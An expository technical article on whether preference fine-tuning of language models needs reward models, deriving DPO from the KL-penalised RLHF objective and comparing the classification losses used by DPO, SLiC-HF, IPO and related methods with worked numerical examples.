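# Whether preference fine-tuning needs reward models or reduces to classification

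## Preference data, reward models and the three questions

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. It normally follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to score responses as the judges would, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shorter method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the judgements, using a loss like that of a yes-or-no classifier. Many developers adopted it, and researchers have argued since then about what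 purpose, if any, the reward model served.

### What one preference pair contains

Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other attributes the colour to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks the first. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response make up a preference pair.

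The label doesn't show how much better the chosen response is, or even whether it is good. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the course textbook, that both responses may be wrong and the chosen one merely less so. Some annotators grade the strength of their preference, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers have commonly discarded the grades and recorded only which response was preferred.

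In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried asking people for absolute scores and found that they could not give them consistently. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. With data this noisy, it is better to train a model to predict the probability that a labeller will prefer a response than to predict the choice itself.

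### The policy and its probabilities

What developers want in the end is a language model that is more likely to write answers like the one about scattering, including for prompts that no annotator ever saw. So it matters what "likely" means here. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, the next-token logits, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

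$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09, the product of the three. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and their probabilities are tiny, so the methods all work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is called the policy, written $\pi$.

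We compare the policy with a frozen copy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. If the reference policy gives our three-token response probability 0.09 and the policy now gives it 0.18, the log of the ratio is $\log 2$, about 0.69. This log-ratio is the basic measure of how far training has moved the policy on a given response.

### From comparisons to a reward model

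To get from labels to a score one needs an assumption about how judges choose. The standard one is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. A neural network outputs any real number, positive or negative, so one writes the strength as $e^{r}$ and calls $r$ the reward. Dividing numerator and denominator by the winner's strength then gives

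$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

Suppose the answer about scattering has reward 3 and the vague answer reward 2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)=1/(1+0.368)\approx 0.73$. The model predicts that a judge will prefer the scattering answer 73% of the time, odds of about 2.7 to 1. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Rewards of 103 and 102 give 73% again, since only the difference enters. (The closeness to the labellers' agreement rate above is a coincidence. Two judges who each pick the same favourite with probability 0.73 agree with each other only 61% of the time.)

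Fitting a reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Developers take a copy of the language model, remove the layer that produces next-token logits, and put in its place a small linear layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of the response and outputs one number. Lambert derives the loss from the formula above. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ it is

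$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The quantity in the brackets is the margin. (Some code calls it "logits", but it is different from the next-token logits.) At a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the vague answer, the margin would have been −1 and the loss 1.31. The slope of the loss has size $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, so the push on the margin is stronger when the model has the order wrong (0.73 here) than when it already ranks the pair as the annotator did (0.27).

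The last layer of the reward model is a logistic regression. Write $h(x,y)$ for the internal state and $w$ for the weights of the added layer, so that the reward is $w\cdot h(x,y)$. The predicted probability that $y_c$ is preferred to $y_r$ is then $\sigma\big(w\cdot(h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r))\big)$, which is the formula for logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. It has no intercept, because any constant cancels. Unlike in textbook logistic regression, the rest of the network learns the features at the same time. Economists know the same construction as a binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. Preference fine-tuning therefore already included classification before anyone proposed removing reward models.

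Because the constant cancels, one can add any amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, and a different amount for the next prompt, without changing any predicted preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons supervise only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The zero point is therefore a convention. OpenAI's team shifted the InstructGPT reward model so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

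The labels within one prompt are also correlated, which can cause a naive classifier to overfit. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, each labeller ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch element prevented this.

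### Optimising the policy against the reward

A reward model scores text and writes none. The second stage of RLHF changes the policy so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy writes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. In practice, each sampled response's score is its reward minus $\beta$ times its log-ratio. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 for a response that the policy has made twice as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The response would have to be about 22,000 times as likely for the penalty to cancel one unit of reward.

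Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the policy's output. It also keeps that output close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. A reward model trained only on comparisons of ordinary answers may give a high score to a strange string that no judge would like. In their experiments on style, where the labellers judged only the mood of a passage, the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

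This objective is hard to maximise because the average runs over the policy's own output. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes about $10^{113}$ possible responses to each prompt. That is too many to sum over, so the average is estimated from samples. Strictly speaking, the expected reward varies smoothly with the policy's weights, but its gradient is hard to compute. Rafailov and colleagues call the objective not differentiable because sampling picks discrete tokens, and a gradient cannot pass back from the reward through a discrete pick to the weights.

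Reinforcement learning estimates that slope. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes the response's tokens more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm, also limits how far one update can go. The method works but takes a lot of computation. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million episodes of writing and scoring per policy, and a training run has to hold several large networks at once and generate text throughout. InstructGPT was trained this way, and labellers preferred its largest model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

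### Three questions and a fourth variable

The statement that preference fine-tuning "reduces to classification" can be an answer to any of three questions:

1. Is the training loss a classification loss?
2. Does training need a separate reward model?
3. Does it need the Bradley-Terry assumption?

Answering one of the three questions does not settle the others. Reward-model training uses a classification loss and produces a separate reward model. DPO keeps the logistic loss but needs no separate model, because it replaces the rewards with the policy's own log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues state that their method still relies on a preference model of the Bradley-Terry type, just as RLHF does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* argues that when annotators want different things, fitting a single reward to their pooled labels amounts to a hidden rule for weighing them against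 each other, and that DPO inherits this rule because it uses the same formula.

Lambert calls the assumption a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) adopt it for most of their analysis in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, but acknowledge that it is unreasonable for labels pooled across many raters, because no single reward may be able to represent the raters' joint preferences.

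Experiments that compare DPO with RLHF usually also change where the responses come from. In offline training, the responses are a fixed set collected beforehand. In online training, the current policy writes new responses as it learns, and a person, a reward model or another language model labels them. DPO in its original form is offline, while PPO is inherently online. If PPO performs better, the reason might be the reward model or the fresh responses. Swamy and colleagues add that it might also be the optimiser, which is why they used the DPO optimiser for both sides of their own experiments.

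Older papers use "online" and "offline" differently. For Ziegler and colleagues, "online" meant collecting new human labels and retraining the reward model while the policy trained, but their "offline" policies also sampled fresh text throughout training. Labellers preferred the online version 71% of the time on one summarisation task and had no clear preference on the style tasks. This comparison tests the effect of updating the reward model's data, so it isn't evidence about DPO.

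Nothing ties direct methods to old data. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current policy writes two responses, a prompted language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair. The same scheme runs with a squared loss or a hinge-type loss in place of the logistic one. The combinations in use include these:

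| Procedure | Loss on preference labels | Separate reward model | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Logistic, fits the reward model | Yes, as the target of optimisation | Yes |
| Original DPO | Logistic, fits the policy | No | No |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Logistic, fits the policy | Yes, but only to label pairs | Yes |
| Online AI feedback | Logistic, squared or hinge-type, fits the policy | No, a prompted language model labels pairs | Yes |

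Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, came close to varying only how fresh the responses were. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the DPO loss, used one existing reward model to pick the best and worst of each batch of responses, and varied how often the generating model received the latest weights. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as judge, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons, compared with 53.2% after offline DPO and 83.1% after fully online DPO. Updating the generating model only every ten steps gave 81.6%. GRPO, a relative of PPO that optimises the reward model's scores directly, reached 75.2%.

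With the loss and the source of labels held constant, fresh responses thus added about 30 points, or about 22 points with a different judge. The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered less, and GRPO scored higher on a second benchmark with that other judge. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers and no reward model was used, offline DPO solved 53.7% of one test set, while every run with regularly refreshed responses solved between 57.2% and 58.9%. These results come from one fairly small model, but they are enough to make any comparison of offline DPO with online PPO poor evidence about reward models themselves. The instruction-following runs also cannot show that a reward model is unnecessary, because one supplied the labels in all of them.

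## How the reward model is rewritten as the policy's own log-probabilities

DPO replaces the reward with $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues derived this substitution from the second stage of RLHF, which trains the policy to maximise reward minus the KL penalty. A formula gives the optimal policy for any reward function, and they solved it for the reward.

### The optimal policy for a given reward

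Fix one prompt $x$, and write $\ell_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of a response $y$. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms of the objective fit into one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(x,y)\big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ gathers everything under one logarithm:

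$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This would be the KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Its sum, the partition function, is

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

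$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})-\log Z(x)$. The choice of policy has no effect on $Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the best policy is $\pi^{*}$ itself.

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Take a prompt with only three possible responses and set $\beta$ to 1:

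| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability times $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to 2.793, which is $Z(x)$. The average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference policy to 1.35, with a KL penalty of 0.32, so the objective is 1.03. A policy that always wrote C would get a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of $\log 5$, about 1.61. Its objective would be 0.39, lower than the reference policy's 0.70.

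With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum puts more than 99.9% of the probability on C. With $\beta$ at 10, it barely differs from the reference policy, with probabilities of 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227.

All of this was known before 2023. In *From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up to the DPO paper, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call the solution well known and cite work from 2008 for it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already applied it to language models and interpreted it as a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the weight of the evidence and $\pi^{*}$ is the posterior. Reinforcement learning then approximates the posterior.

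An approximation is necessary because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many responses to compute it exactly. Reinforcement learning avoids computing the sum by sampling responses, while in DPO the sum cancels.

### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^{*}$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell_{\pi^{*}}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

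Adding $\log Z(x)=1.027$ to each log-ratio in the last column of the table gives the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Because this offset is the same for all three responses, the log-ratios rise by exactly 1 from A to B and from B to C, as the rewards do.

The offset $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Substituting the expression for the reward therefore gives

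$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi^{*}}(x,y_1)-\beta\,\ell_{\pi^{*}}(x,y_2)\big).$$

For C against B this is $\sigma(0.973+0.027)=\sigma(1)$, or 73%, the same prediction that the rewards 2 and 1 give.

$Z(x)$ cancels only when responses to the same prompt are compared. If an annotator gave a single response seven out of ten, $Z(x)$ would stay in the formula. It also cancels for rankings of several responses. Rafailov and colleagues show this by making the same substitution in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices from the remaining responses. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that practitioners use this version far less.

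Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, object that the substitution hides an assumption, namely that the optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. They are right that it need not. They rewrite the formula as

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_r\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)}{\beta},$$

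so a reference policy that strongly favours the rejected response can outweigh the difference in reward.

But the algebra does not depend on the assumption. In the example with $\beta$ at 10, the optimal policy still gives A a probability of 0.465 and B only 0.308, although B has the higher reward. The implicit reward is still exactly 1 higher for B, so the predicted preference is correct. The objection describes a consequence of the KL penalty, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF produces the same ordering in such cases.

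### The loss on one preference pair

So far the formula describes the optimal policy for the judges' true reward, and nobody has that policy. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c)-\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)\Big).$$

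This loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as the score. The expression in the large brackets is the margin.

The loss depends on four numbers, the log-probabilities of two responses under the policy and the reference policy. The responses come from the dataset, so training generates no text, and the gradient doesn't have to pass through a discrete choice of token. The reference policy is frozen, so developers can compute its two log-probabilities in advance. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

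Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. The chosen response has log-probability −40 and the rejected one −45. Both log-ratios are zero at the start, so the margin is 0, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. After some training the log-probabilities are −42 and −50:

- The implicit reward of the chosen response is $0.1\times(-42+40)=-0.2$.
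- The implicit reward of the rejected response is $0.1\times(-50+45)=-0.5$.
- The margin is $-0.2+0.5=0.3$.
- The predicted probability is $\sigma(0.3)\approx 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574\approx 0.554$.

The loss fell even though the chosen response is now only about 14% as likely as it was. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it falls whenever the rejected response loses more log-probability than the chosen one. In the code Lambert reproduces, the variable "logits" is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$ and equals 3 here. The code also records the two implicit rewards. A negative reward for the chosen response means that response has become less likely than under the reference policy.

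The loss contains no separate KL term, but $\beta$ still controls how far the policy has to move from the reference policy. If judges prefer one response 90% of the time, the matching margin is $\log 9$, about 2.2. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must rise ninefold from their value under the reference policy. With $\beta$ at 0.1, they must rise by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that increase could come from making every token of the chosen response about 6% more likely and every token of the rejected one about 5% less likely. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

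The derivation takes the reference policy as given, but developers often reuse preference data generated by another model. When that model was not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses alone and used the result as the reference policy. They did this to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the responses in the data.

### The gradient and its weight

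Write $u$ for the margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference policy is constant, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $u$. Together these give

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\nabla_\theta\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\Big].$$

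(An appendix of the DPO paper prints the weight with the two responses swapped. The main text has it right.)

A training step moves against the gradient, in the direction of the square bracket, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ weights each pair, just as in reward-model training. It equals the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the rejected response being preferred. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, labels it "how wrong". In the worked example it goes from 0.5 to 0.43. The weight is 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −3 and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3.

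The reference policy enters the gradient only through this weight. At the first step the weight is 0.5 for every pair, even those where the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, because the margin measures change from the reference policy and the policy has not changed yet.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, so that every pair counted equally throughout. On summarisation, that model wrote long runs of one repeated word. A log-probability has no lower bound, so training without the weight keeps lowering the rejected response's log-probability indefinitely. In DPO, the weight shrinks once the policy separates the pair well, so the pair has less effect on further training.

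### Equivalent rewards and Theorem 1

The derivation discards the offset $\beta\log Z(x)$, which raises the question of whether anything is lost with it. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)\quad\text{for some function } f.$$

Reward functions that differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt form a class. They predict the same preferences, so preference data cannot distinguish them. The second stage of RLHF can use any of them, because they all have the same optimal policy. Adding $f(x)$ multiplies every term $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and their sum $Z(x)$ by the same factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the terms are divided by $Z(x)$. In the three-response example, rewards of 100, 101 and 102 lead to the same probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

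Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that, if $\beta$ is positive and the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero, every class contains a reward of the form

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell_\pi(x,y)$$

for some policy $\pi$. The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. What remains is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of that reward's optimal policy.

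An accompanying proposition shows that each class has only one such member. If there were two, their policies would differ by the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ on every response to a prompt. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so the factor is 1 and $f(x)$ is zero. For the rewards 0, 1 and 2, this member is the last column of the table.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that leaving the offset out of reinforcement learning does not change the optimum but can make the gradient estimates very noisy. PPO implementations compensate with a learned estimate of the expected score, and some developers subtract the score of a human-written answer, while DPO needs no such correction.

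The theorem covers every possible policy, meaning every assignment of probabilities to responses. A given network can represent only some of these policies, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then learn a reward that differs from the true one by more than an offset. So although the theorem guarantees that writing the reward as a log-ratio excludes no class of rewards in principle, a particular language model may be unable to fit the judges' reward.

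The derivation also treats a whole response as one choice, although a language model generates it token by token. *From r to Q* repeats the argument for individual tokens. Let $V$ be the value of an unfinished response, roughly the expected future reward under the optimal policy, minus the KL penalty. Then $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals that token's reward plus the resulting change in $V$.

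Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 2 at the end and nothing before. Let $V$ be 1.0 at the prompt, 1.4 after the first token, 1.9 after the second and 0 once the response is complete. The tokens' implicit rewards are then 0.4, 0.5 and $2-1.9=0.1$. They add up to 1.0, the reward of 2 minus the value at the prompt. That value takes the place of $\beta\log Z(x)$ and cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

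The optimal policy thus spreads a single final score over the tokens according to how much each one improved the chances of a high score. But the classes of equivalent rewards are also larger at the token level, where two rewards are equivalent if they differ by the change in some function of the text written so far. Comparisons of whole responses therefore cannot show whether the judges' reward comes at the last token or along the way.

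### What remains of the reward model

DPO removes the separate reward network and the later stage in which the policy generates responses for that network to score. Like RLHF, it keeps the frozen reference policy.

DPO still fits a reward function to the preference labels. Lambert describes DPO as learning a reward model at its core, and considers it a common misunderstanding that it learns only a policy. The trained policy can be used to score any response to a prompt. The score is $\beta$ times the difference between the response's log-probability under the trained policy and its log-probability under the reference model. These scores rank responses to the same prompt, but they have an unknown offset for each prompt, as do the scores of an explicit reward model fitted only to comparisons.

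The optimal policy for the implicit reward is already known, because it is $\pi_\theta$ itself. Putting $\hat r_\theta$ into the formula for $\pi^{*}$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})=\pi_\theta$, with $Z(x)$ equal to 1. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states as a lemma that every policy is the KL-penalised optimum of its own implicit reward. This holds at every step of training, including the first, when the implicit reward is zero everywhere and the optimum is the reference policy. If a developer used a DPO-trained policy's implicit reward as the reward model and ran the second stage of RLHF with the same $\beta$ and reference policy, a perfect optimiser would return the DPO-trained policy unchanged.

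## Which classification losses these methods use

DPO trains the policy with the loss that developers already used to fit reward models. That loss is one of several standard losses for binary classification, and researchers have tried most of the others in its place. They have also changed the score that the loss is applied to, and some methods don't use preference pairs.

### The input, the label and the score

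A binary classifier computes a score for an input and predicts one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe how preference data fit this scheme. The input is a prompt with two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The label is +1 if the judge preferred $y_1$ and −1 if the judge preferred $y_2$. The score is the reward of $y_1$ minus the reward of $y_2$. In DPO both rewards are implicit, so the policy itself acts as the classifier.

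Datasets normally list the chosen response first, so every label is +1 and the score equals the margin. A classifier that always output +1 would then be right every time. The policy cannot benefit from the order in this way, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score.

The classifier's accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Accuracy is a poor training target because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the sign of any margin, so the gradient is usually zero. Developers instead minimise a function $f(u)$ of the margin $u$ that is high when $u$ is negative.

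In principle, a classifier could read both responses together and combine them in any way. Scoring each response separately and taking the difference is more restrictive. Tang and colleagues attribute this restriction to the aim of maximising a reward, which assumes that all responses can be ranked from best to worst.

### From next-token logits to the margin

DPO has no added scoring layer like an explicit reward model's, so its score comes from the next-token logits. Write $z_t(v)$ for the logit of token $v$ at position $t$. The log-probability of a response is

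$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t\Big[z_t(y_t)-\log\sum_v e^{z_t(v)}\Big].$$

The margin combines four such sums, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference policy.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and the reference policy's logits at the first position are 1, 1 and 0. Training raises the logit of A to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. The log-probability of A rises by 0.454, and those of B and C each fall by 0.546 because the three probabilities must sum to one.

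If the chosen response starts with A and the rejected one with B, this position adds $\beta\times(0.454+0.546)=\beta$ to the margin. This equals $\beta$ times the change in the gap between the two logits, because both tokens follow the same text and the normalising term cancels. At later positions the tokens follow different text, so the normalising terms differ and stay in the margin. If both responses share an opening, the tokens in it add nothing to the margin.

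The score also grows with response length. If training makes every token of a 200-token response 1% more likely, the log-ratio rises by about 2, compared with 0.2 for a 20-token response.

An explicit reward model can raise the scores of all responses at once. A policy's probabilities must sum to one, so its implicit reward can rise for some responses only if it falls for others. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that the implicit reward, averaged over text sampled from the reference policy, equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative once the policy has changed. In the three-token example, the reference probabilities are 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, and the average log-ratio is about −0.12.

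### Next-token logits as estimates of future reward

*From r to Q* also offers an interpretation of the logits themselves. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect after taking it. Here the action is the next token and the situation is the text so far, $s$. The objective includes a KL penalty, so the best policy does not always pick the token with the highest Q-value. It picks tokens with probabilities

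$$\pi^*(v\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,v)-V(s))/\beta},\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_v e^{Q(s,v)/\beta}.$$

Q-values of this kind are called soft. The formula is the same softmax that a language model applies to its logits, so one can read $\beta$ times each logit as a soft Q-value, with the KL penalty included in the future reward. The value $V$ of the text so far is then $\beta$ times the log of the softmax denominator. If $\beta$ is 1 and the logits are 2, 1 and 0, $V$ is 2.41, slightly above the best token's Q-value of 2.

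Every language model's logits are optimal soft Q-values for some reward function, even if the model was not trained on preference labels. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this reward function may be badly behaved. How closely it matches the judges' true reward function after DPO training depends on the data.

Only the differences between token logits at the same position have a fixed meaning, so a single logit also can't be read as a forecast. Adding 5 to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises every Q-value there by $5\beta$. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) similarly proves that optimal logits and optimal Q-values deviate from their respective averages by the same amounts. It uses this result to justify reinforcement learning with a trained model's logits as rewards for individual tokens.

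Rafailov and colleagues tested the interpretation on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The altered words stood out in the token-level implicit rewards, while the rewards for the rest of the summary stayed about the same. Although the training labels covered only whole summaries, the policy had learned which words mattered. The example was hand-picked, and the researchers call for larger studies.

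A second test used beam search to find high-probability summaries. If a DPO policy's logits are Q-values, searching for its most probable text amounts to searching for text with a high reward. Keeping five candidate continuations at each step instead of one improved win rates by 10 to 15% on 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, much as when a policy over-optimises an explicit reward model. Beam search also helps summarisation models that have had no preference training, so the improvement alone is weak evidence that the logits are Q-values.

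### Logistic, hinge and squared losses

Tang and colleagues take any loss $f$ that could fit a reward model to comparisons and replace the explicit rewards with implicit ones. They call the resulting family generalised preference optimisation (GPO). If the minimisation is exact, the resulting policy is provably the KL-penalised optimum for the reward function that minimises the same loss.

DPO uses the logistic loss. SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) uses the hinge loss of support vector machines. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared loss. Its inventors proposed the method because DPO can push margins up without limit. Tang and colleagues add three losses from the classification literature that had no counterpart in preference fine-tuning. The table gives each loss at four margins, with its slope in brackets.

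| Loss | $f(u)$ | $u=-1$ | $u=0$ | $u=1$ | $u=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | 1.31 (−0.73) | 0.69 (−0.50) | 0.31 (−0.27) | 0.05 (−0.05) |
| Hinge (SLiC-HF) | $\max(0,1-u)$ | 2 (−1) | 1 (−1) | 0 (corner) | 0 (0) |
| Squared (IPO) | $(u-1)^2$ | 4 (−4) | 1 (−2) | 0 (0) | 4 (+4) |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | 2.72 (−2.72) | 1 (−1) | 0.37 (−0.37) | 0.05 (−0.05) |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-u)^2$ | 4 (−4) | 1 (−2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
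| Savage | $1/(1+e^{u})^2$ | 0.53 (−0.29) | 0.25 (−0.25) | 0.07 (−0.11) | 0.002 (−0.004) |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shows that a training step multiplies the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability by $-\beta f'(u)$ and that of the rejected response by $+\beta f'(u)$, where $f'(u)$ is the slope of the loss. For a given pair, the losses therefore differ only in the size of the update and, in one case, its direction. At a margin of 3, the logistic loss still raises the margin slightly, the hinge loss produces no update, and the squared loss lowers the margin towards 1.

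The Savage loss has its steepest slope near zero and flattens again for badly misranked pairs, which makes it robust to wrong labels. It can't be convex, since it never exceeds 1, although Tang and colleagues list it with the convex losses.

The losses also reach their minimums at different margins. Suppose many judges label the same pair, a share $p$ of them prefer the first response, and the policy can fit the pair exactly. The logistic loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(p/(1-p))$, the squared loss at $2p-1$, and the hinge loss at 1 whenever $p$ is above one half. When support for the first response rises from 60% to 90%, the best margin rises from 0.41 to 2.20 under the logistic loss and from 0.2 to 0.8 under the squared loss, but stays at 1 under the hinge loss. A policy trained with the hinge loss can learn which response most judges prefer, but not how large the majority is.

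*Cal-DPO* (2024) suggests that the hinge and squared losses may have an advantage because neither requires the Bradley-Terry model. Both drop the logistic function but still take the difference between two scores as input, so they still assume that each response has a single score.

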